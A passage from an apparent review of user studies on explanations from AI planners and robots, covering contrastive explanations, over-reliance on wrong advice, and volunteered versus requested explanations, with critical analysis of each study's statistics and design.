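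People who tried more plans also had more opportunities to ask questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues divided each person's number of questions by the number of plans they tried. The correlation fell to 0.25 but remained significant, which makes the number of attempts a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out motivation or ability. A better test would randomly limit some people to a few questions, or randomly encourage some to ask more, and then compare their plans.

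Even the contrast between the two interfaces is uncertain. A standard test of the difference between their correlations gives p = 0.005, but p rises to about 0.07 if we use people's ranks instead of their raw numbers, which reduces the influence of a few people with very high counts.

The study had no group without explanations, because Fouilhé and colleagues considered the earlier experiments sufficient evidence that conflict explanations help. But those experiments found no lasting benefit in Rovers, which had 102 conflicts, and the new task had 224. The chat and the menu may therefore have helped equally or not at all. In this study, people who asked nothing were excluded from both groups, but if one interface discouraged more of the weaker planners from asking, the remaining groups would not be comparable.

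### Recognising a plan that doesn't fit

Users often have to judge a finished plan rather than build one. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd and colleagues asked 99 people whether a delivery robot's route was the best available. Each person received a price list to use as their preferences, such as $1 per second of travel, with further charges for collisions and intruding on private areas. Half of the routes were the best possible at those prices, and the robot had chosen the other half using different priorities.

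Every participant saw the route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty also received the system's trade-off explanations, which covered one to three alternative routes.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). This doesn't mean that people were 3.8 times as likely to be right, because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For a typical participant and route, Sukkerd and colleagues' statistical model implies these chances of a correct answer:

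| Route | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's preferences | 68% | 89% |
| Does not fit | 44% | 75% |

Explanations raised acceptance of good routes by 21 percentage points and lowered acceptance of bad ones by 31 points, from 56% to 25%, a combined improvement of 52 points in telling good routes from bad. The split between good and bad routes is approximate because it comes from a model in which explanations have the same effect on the odds for both.

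Participants judged bad routes less accurately than good ones but were just as confident about them. Without an explanation, a typical participant misjudged bad routes more often than not.

The task suited the explanations. Participants knew their preferences to the dollar, so they could work out the total cost of each alternative. If an alternative was cheaper than the robot's route, the robot's route couldn't be the best. Real users rarely know their preferences this precisely. The experiment also doesn't show how much the robot's reasons contributed, since seeing the alternative routes and their costs might have been enough. A third group that saw only the alternatives would have shown this. Participants also didn't ask any questions, because the system chose the foils.

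### Repairing a faulty planning model

In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, the robot had accurate information but sometimes the wrong priorities. Schneider and colleagues instead tested whether people could find mistakes in the planning model. In their 2024 study of CE-MRS, their system for explaining multi-robot plans, 22 people each reviewed six plans for a team of four emergency robots with seven tasks. Two plans had correct inputs, and the inputs for each of the other four contained five errors in the robots' abilities, their speeds or the task requirements.

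Participants first judged each plan without an explanation. If they suspected a mistake, they could propose a different assignment of tasks as a foil, read an explanation comparing it with the original, and correct the inputs. Half received CE-MRS explanations, and the rest received explanations from an earlier contrastive method, which listed changes in the robots' working times or reported that the foil was impossible.

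| | CE-MRS | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements before explanations | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Errors corrected | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary changes, on average | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Correct judgements of the final solution | 18.2% | 22.7% |

CE-MRS users corrected more than twice as many errors as users of the earlier method and made fewer unnecessary changes, but they were no better at knowing whether they had finished. At least one error remained in 75% of the CE-MRS scenarios and in all of the scenarios with the earlier method. Users of the earlier method must therefore have accepted more than three quarters of the faulty solutions as correct.

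The fall between the first and last rows doesn't show that explanations made people's judgement worse. The first judgement included plans with no errors, and spotting a plan with five errors is probably easier than noticing that one remains. But how the explanations work may have contributed to the fall. A CE-MRS explanation shows the abilities of the robots involved in the foil and the requirements of the disputed task. Someone who asks only about the ambulance and the dump truck may never see an error in the data for a fire engine.

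Participants also had to suspect a mistake before they could use the explanations, so a bad plan that looked fine got no further scrutiny. Because both groups received contrastive explanations, the study shows that CE-MRS was better for repairs than the earlier method, but not how either compares with no explanation.

### Following wrong advice

Rejecting bad plans is a stronger test of an explanation than accepting good ones, because someone who trusts every plan will accept all the good ones. To reject a bad plan, a person has to find a reason to disagree with the system.

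Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

Explanations can increase over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave 1,626 people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks were judging whether book and beer reviews were positive and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, explanations were no more useful than showing how confident the AI was.

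Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In their experiment, 240 people assessed used-car prices with advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the separate assessments behind the advice. When these agreed, people followed the advice more often, although in this experiment agreement did not predict whether the advice was right. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more and improved their accuracy, but did not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

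Accuracy can improve in this way because the advice was right 75% of the time. Suppose people make yes-or-no decisions and give the opposite answer whenever they reject the advice. If *q* is the share of advice that is correct, and *a* is the share that people accept, their accuracy is

*q* × *a*(correct) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*(incorrect)).

If an explanation raises the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by (2*q* − 1)*d*, where *q* is the share of advice that is correct. If *q* is 75% and *d* is 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by 10 points even though people are no better at spotting mistakes. If *q* is 25%, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 10 points. An explanation that helps in a study of a reliable planner could therefore do harm when the planner is unreliable.

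These experiments involved single predictions rather than plans, and participants did not ask about foils, but one result is still relevant to contrastive explanations. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting the evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, though they did better overall when they saw only the evidence for the first. Planning systems usually present the foil to show why it is worse, so they may not encourage the same caution.

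Participants in Sukkerd and colleagues' study became better at rejecting bad routes, perhaps because they could check the explanation against their own price list. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on advice depends on whether they can verify it independently. For example, a user who can see the stairs can check the parcel robot's claim that they are closed, which a user at a desk can't do.

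*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) tested people's judgement of plans from a language model and from a conventional planner. The language model's explanations helped people judge whether plans were correct but barely changed their trust. Letting the model refine its plans showed some potential to raise trust but did not improve people's judgement. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit of the explanations and would have made refinement look more useful than it was.

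The form of an explanation can also affect over-reliance. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), 17 people directed a simulated car through a city with advice that was wrong 30% of the time. The explanations came as sentences, decision trees or images with the important areas highlighted. People followed wrong advice significantly less often with sentences than with highlighted images. Sentences were also the most popular form overall, but some participants preferred the form they performed worst with.

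Mistakes were unusually easy to recognise in that experiment because participants knew that an irrelevant reason, such as the radio station, meant the advice was wrong. A planner with an outdated map, however, would give a relevant and plausible reason for a bad route.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should choose measures according to what an explanation is for and who will use it. They distinguish debugging an agent from working alongside one. The first two rows of this table use their measures, and the others are based on the planning experiments.

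| Purpose | What to measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding an agent in order to debug it | Predictions of its next action or goal, or of what would change its action | The explanation may give away the answer |
| Working alongside an agent | Team score, conflicts between teammates, time taken | A team can do well without explanations |
| Choosing between goals | Value of the final plan | Points may not match real preferences |
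| Approving or rejecting plans | Acceptance of good and bad plans | The bad plans may be too easy to spot |
| Correcting a planning model | Errors corrected, unnecessary changes, awareness of remaining errors | People may correct many errors and miss an important one |

The first problem in the table is common with contrastive explanations. For example, the parcel robot might explain that it would have taken the lift if it already had the card. Asking what would have made it take the lift then tests only memory. A better question is what the robot would do if fetching the card took 1 minute instead of 5. The lift route would then take 5 minutes in total and the hallway 6, so someone who understood the explanation should predict that the robot would take the lift.

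Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without explanations in every study, partly to check whether people can guess the answers. They warn that time is a noisy measure, and a fast answer may be careless rather than well informed.

They also think questions about confidence and understanding can be useful if researchers compare the answers with performance. Sukkerd and colleagues did this by combining confidence and correctness in a score from −4 (completely confident and wrong) to +4 (completely confident and right). For routes that didn't fit the person's preferences, their model implies an average score of about −0.2 without explanations and 1.5 with them.

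## Explanations offered unasked compared with explanations on request

About a quarter of first-time users in Eifler and colleagues' experiments never asked a question, although they had a tool for asking. An agent that volunteers explanations would reach these users, but it would have to infer what puzzles them.

### Who starts, when, and whose foil

Researchers use "proactive" both for explanations that the agent volunteers and for explanations that it gives early, but an agent can do either without the other. The parcel robot can say "I'm taking the hallway because the lift needs a card" before it sets off, on the way or after the delivery, and each time it might be volunteering the explanation or answering a question.

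A third choice is who supplies the foil. A user who presses a button marked "explain" requests an explanation but names no foil. A user who tells the robot to take the lift supplies a foil without requesting an explanation, and the robot may then volunteer one. If an experiment changes two of these choices at once, its results can't show which one mattered.

### What the agent has to guess

A proactive agent must first predict whether its behaviour will surprise the user, guess the foil and judge whether an explanation is worth the interruption. If the parcel robot wrongly guesses that the user is thinking of the stairs, it will explain that they are closed, and the user will still wonder why it didn't take the lift. A minimally complete explanation avoids the guess by covering every alternative, but it may tell users about routes they had never considered.

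Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, call anticipatory explanations "somewhat of an oxymoron", because an explanation responds to a thought the listener has already had. They make an exception for cases where there is good evidence that many people would interpret a situation the same way.

But asking for an explanation takes effort. Chiou and colleagues count five steps: working out what information is missing, forming a request, making it, watching for the reply and processing it. Receiving an unrequested explanation takes only the last two. A person also has to notice a problem before asking about it. A user who wrongly assumes that the parcel robot avoids the lift because the lift is broken has no reason to ask, and might call a repair company.

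Explanations can also do harm. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) cites evidence that they can cause stress, add to mental load and reduce trust by revealing flaws in a system that seemed flawless, though that loss of trust may be deserved. It proposes watching for signs that a user needs help, and lists 17 kinds of user behaviour, such as going back and forth between screens, and eight kinds of system event. Such signs could help an agent decide when to offer an explanation, but they don't show which foil the user has in mind.

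### Doing what the user expects

An agent can avoid some questions by choosing the plan that the user expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, weigh the extra cost of such a plan against the length of the explanation it saves. Their system chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E that minimize

|E| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C*(Mᴿ)).

|E| is the number of corrections, and the bracket is how much the plan's cost exceeds that of the best plan in the agent's model. The agent must be able to carry out π, and π must be optimal in the user's model after the corrections. The designer sets α, the number of corrections the agent would make to save one unit of cost.

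Suppose a robot can take a hallway in 6 minutes or an outdoor path in 8, and the user wrongly believes the hallway is blocked. The path needs no correction but takes 2 extra minutes, so it scores 2α. The hallway needs one correction and no extra time, so it scores 1. If α is below 0.5, the robot takes the path and says nothing. If α is above 0.5, it takes the hallway and explains that it is open.

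The average figures from Chakraborti and colleagues' search-and-rescue game show how a compromise can win:

| Route | Corrections | Cost to the robot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| What the commander expects | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

The expected route has the lowest score when α is below about 0.13, the compromise when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's best route when α is above 0.5. These are averages over different maps, so the thresholds for any one map would differ.

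When the user expects something impossible, even the least surprising plan needs an explanation. In a demonstration, the commander expected the robot to use a passage that rubble had blocked. With a low α, the robot cleared the rubble from a different corridor and made one correction, telling the commander that the expected passage was blocked. With a higher α, it went through gaps left by collapsed walls, which took three corrections. In the parcel example, α makes no difference. The user expects the robot to ride the lift without a card, which it can't do, and once the user knows about the card, fetching it never looks like the best plan. The robot therefore has to take the hallway and make both corrections.

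The search for a plan and its corrections can be slow. On six benchmark problems, it took 1 to 45 seconds when the two models differed in two statements, and 53 seconds to 93 minutes when they differed in ten. The system has to run the search only once per problem, because it can reuse the results for any value of α.

The formula counts only the agent's costs, not the effort users spend checking a plan or reading a correction. In the game, some participants asked for explanations much more readily than others, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α separately for each user. The formula also omits the value of what an explanation teaches. A user who sees the robot take the outdoor path every day without an explanation will go on believing that the hallway is blocked.

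### Explaining during the plan

A long explanation at the start may be more than a busy person can take in. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore break it into parts and deliver each part shortly before the actions it explains. The system compares the agent's plan with the plan that looks best in the user's model, and supplies corrections when the two are about to diverge. There are three versions:

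- **Matching everything so far.** The agent's actions up to this point must match the start of the plan that the user now expects. A later correction could make an earlier action look odd, so in practice the system has to work out all the parts before the agent sets off.
- **Matching the next action.** Only the next action has to be what the user expects. This assumes that a busy person won't look back.
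- **Matching any good plan.** The actions so far must match the start of at least one plan that is optimal in the user's model. To check this, the system finds the cost of the best plan in that model, then the cost of the best plan that begins with the agent's actions. If the costs are equal, it says nothing.

On ten benchmark problems, each part averaged 1.0 to 1.7 corrections, while the minimally complete explanations had three to six. The third version also needed the fewest corrections in total, two to five.

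Zakershahrak and colleagues then recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover. They withheld some facts about the task, such as that the rover must calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants marked each of 30 actions as questionable or not. Two of the actions were random and did not belong in the plan. Participants also had spatial puzzles to solve.

| How the explanation arrived | Actions marked questionable | Accuracy |
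|---|---|---|
| In parts, matched to the plan (three versions) | 4.9 to 5.3 | 85% to 87% |
| All at once | 7.3 | 80% |
| In parts, split at random | 8.8 | 75% |

Splitting the explanation at random did worse than giving it all at once, so the benefit seems to come from giving people each fact when they need it. The groups that received matched parts also reported a lower workload than the other two groups.

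However, Zakershahrak and colleagues analysed only 94 of the 150 responses, because they excluded people who failed to identify the random actions. The results therefore show mainly that well-timed explanations reduced false alarms, and provide little evidence about whether they help people catch bad actions. Participants could not ask questions, so the study compares only ways of offering unrequested explanations.

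### Surprise as a trigger

Gervasio and colleagues' proposal to explain surprising actions in advance assumes that surprise predicts when people want explanations. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested this assumption in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They gave 33 people written scenarios about a kitchen robot, with a still image. In one, the robot is asked to put used cups in the dishwasher, but goes to open the dishwasher before collecting any cups. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain.

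Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). Based on the statistical model, an estimated 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, rising to 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at a rating of 3. A robot that explained only very surprising actions would leave many people without an explanation they wanted. But participants gave up nothing by saying yes, and they might have felt differently about a robot that interrupted them all day. Each person also gave several responses, which the analysis appears to treat as independent, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

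Wang and colleagues turned the finding into a rule. For each action *a*, the robot stores a set N(*a*) of actions that the user expects to come next. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. If the sets start empty, the robot explains each pair of consecutive actions the first time it occurs. The sets can also start with familiar pairs, such as opening a door and going through it. Each user can have separate sets.

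If the parcel robot's user expects it to enter the lift after reaching the lobby, the robot explains its action the first time it turns towards the hallway. It doesn't explain the second time, even if the reason has changed because the lift is now out of order. The set also contains a likely foil, the lift, but the method doesn't use it. The robot instead reports the conditions that led to the action and the steps it will take to change them. Participants had rated explanations built around the key conditions most useful, at 4.4 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for only naming the action and 1.6 for stating the overall goal. Wang and colleagues implemented the rule in a simulated household but did not test it with users.

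*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* describes agents that instead explain themselves when events depart from their own plan. With this trigger, the parcel robot would explain itself if it found the hallway blocked. It would stay silent on its first trip down the hallway, even though the trip surprises the user, because everything goes to plan.

### Before or after a failure

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, found a clear preference for what they call proactive explanations. They use "reactive" for an explanation that comes after a failure, not one that answers a question. The robot started every explanation in their experiment.

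In one study, 186 people watched three videos of a robot that failed to put a screw into a parts tray, called a caddy. In one video, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In another, it named the step that had failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." In the third, it monitored the assumptions behind its plan and reported when one no longer held, before attempting the step.

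| | No details | After the failure | Before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Participants who preferred it | 7 | 49 | 127 |
| Identified the cause: screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause: screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The early message was also the only one that gave the underlying cause, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and content. Content evidently affected even judgements of timing. The first two messages came at the same point in the task, but participants rated the timing of the more detailed one as more appropriate (4.35 against 3.76 out of 7). A fairer test would add a late message that gives the cause and an early one that doesn't.

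### Asking compared with being told

Chiou and colleagues compared explanations on request with volunteered ones more directly. Sixty people worked with a robot to find victims in a collapsed building, simulated in the video game Minecraft. A trained researcher secretly controlled the robot, which left its planned route whenever it met rubble or a new opening. Participants watched its video feed, talked to it by text and marked what they saw on a map. There were four groups of 15:

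- The robot explained every departure from the plan, and answered any further questions.
- The robot explained only when asked.
- The robot explained only when asked, but participants had started the conversation with it during training.
- The robot never explained.

Chiou and colleagues added the third group because most people in a pilot study made no requests. The training led participants to ask more questions about matters such as the robot's location, but not more "why" questions.

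The four groups did not differ significantly overall in victims found, map accuracy, workload or trust. People who always received explanations drew more accurate maps than the specially trained group (p = 0.020), but not more accurate maps than either of the other two groups. This was one of six pairwise comparisons, and a standard correction for that number would raise p to 0.12. Chiou and colleagues sensibly recommend that robots volunteer explanations and also answer questions, but their results only weakly support this advice.

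The task may not have needed explanations, in which case it would not matter whether they were offered unasked or given on request. Participants could often see the rubble for themselves on the video feed, and the group that never got an explanation did about as well as the rest.

In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, Negrilă (2024) divided 40 people supervising a robot into two groups. One group always saw visual explanations, and the other saw them only on request. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. However, with about 20 people in each, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A constant display is also easier to ignore than a robot that speaks, so the study tested only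 a mild form of unasked explanation.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reports a study of people supervising a system that steers ships away from collisions. Participants liked explanations that compared the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, but their comments suggested that the system could provide these on demand rather than in every situation.

### When the system predicts the foil

A system can also volunteer a contrastive explanation that uses the foil a typical person would have in mind. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* with 628 people, who had to pick the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, notes that many people would choose resistance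 training, and explains that pilates does more for flexibility.

Buçinca and colleagues trained a model to predict the foil, using choices that other people had made without help. The foil was the choice the model rated most likely, apart from the AI's recommendation. The system then compared the foil with the recommended exercise on intensity, goals and preferences, and a language model turned the differences into sentences.

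Participants made five decisions without help, 14 with one kind of assistance and then five more without help. The table shows their accuracy in the last five, adjusted for their accuracy in the first five.

| Assistance | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation, predicted foil | 47% |
| Contrastive explanation, participant's own choice as the foil | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation, random foil | 41% |
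| Explanation of the AI's choice only | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

Participants learned significantly more from predicted foils than from explanations of the AI's choice alone (p = 0.02). The advantage over random foils was less certain (p = 0.09), perhaps because most of the seven exercises were reasonable choices for most characters. The comparison with the group without AI help is less reliable because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people with very low accuracy only from the groups with it.

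A person's own choice worked no better as a foil than a predicted one. Participants whose own choice was the foil had to choose first and then read why the AI's choice was better. They felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a predicted foil before choosing. They hadn't asked for an explanation either, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when they raise a foil themselves.

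While the AI was helping, people given explanations with predicted foils were no more accurate (56%) than people given explanations of the AI's choice alone (58%). Over-reliance was no lower either, as both groups followed the AI 58% of the time when it was wrong. The design made mistakes hard to catch. Whenever the AI recommended a wrong exercise, the foil was also wrong, so people never saw a correct option in the comparison.

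It is unclear how much of this would carry over to plans. There were only seven exercises, the same ones every time, so a model could learn which mistakes were common. A planning problem can have millions of valid plans, and the next problem may have a different set. A planner that knew the user's model could use the best plan under that model as the foil, but it would still have to decide which part of that plan the user cares about.

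People may also be less able to reuse what they learn. Knowing that pilates improves flexibility helps with the next character who wants to be more flexible. The parcel robot's user can likewise apply "the lift needs a card" to later deliveries, but the comparison of 6 minutes with 9 holds only for trips that start without a card. Buçinca and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so it isn't known how long the improvement lasts, even for exercise choices.
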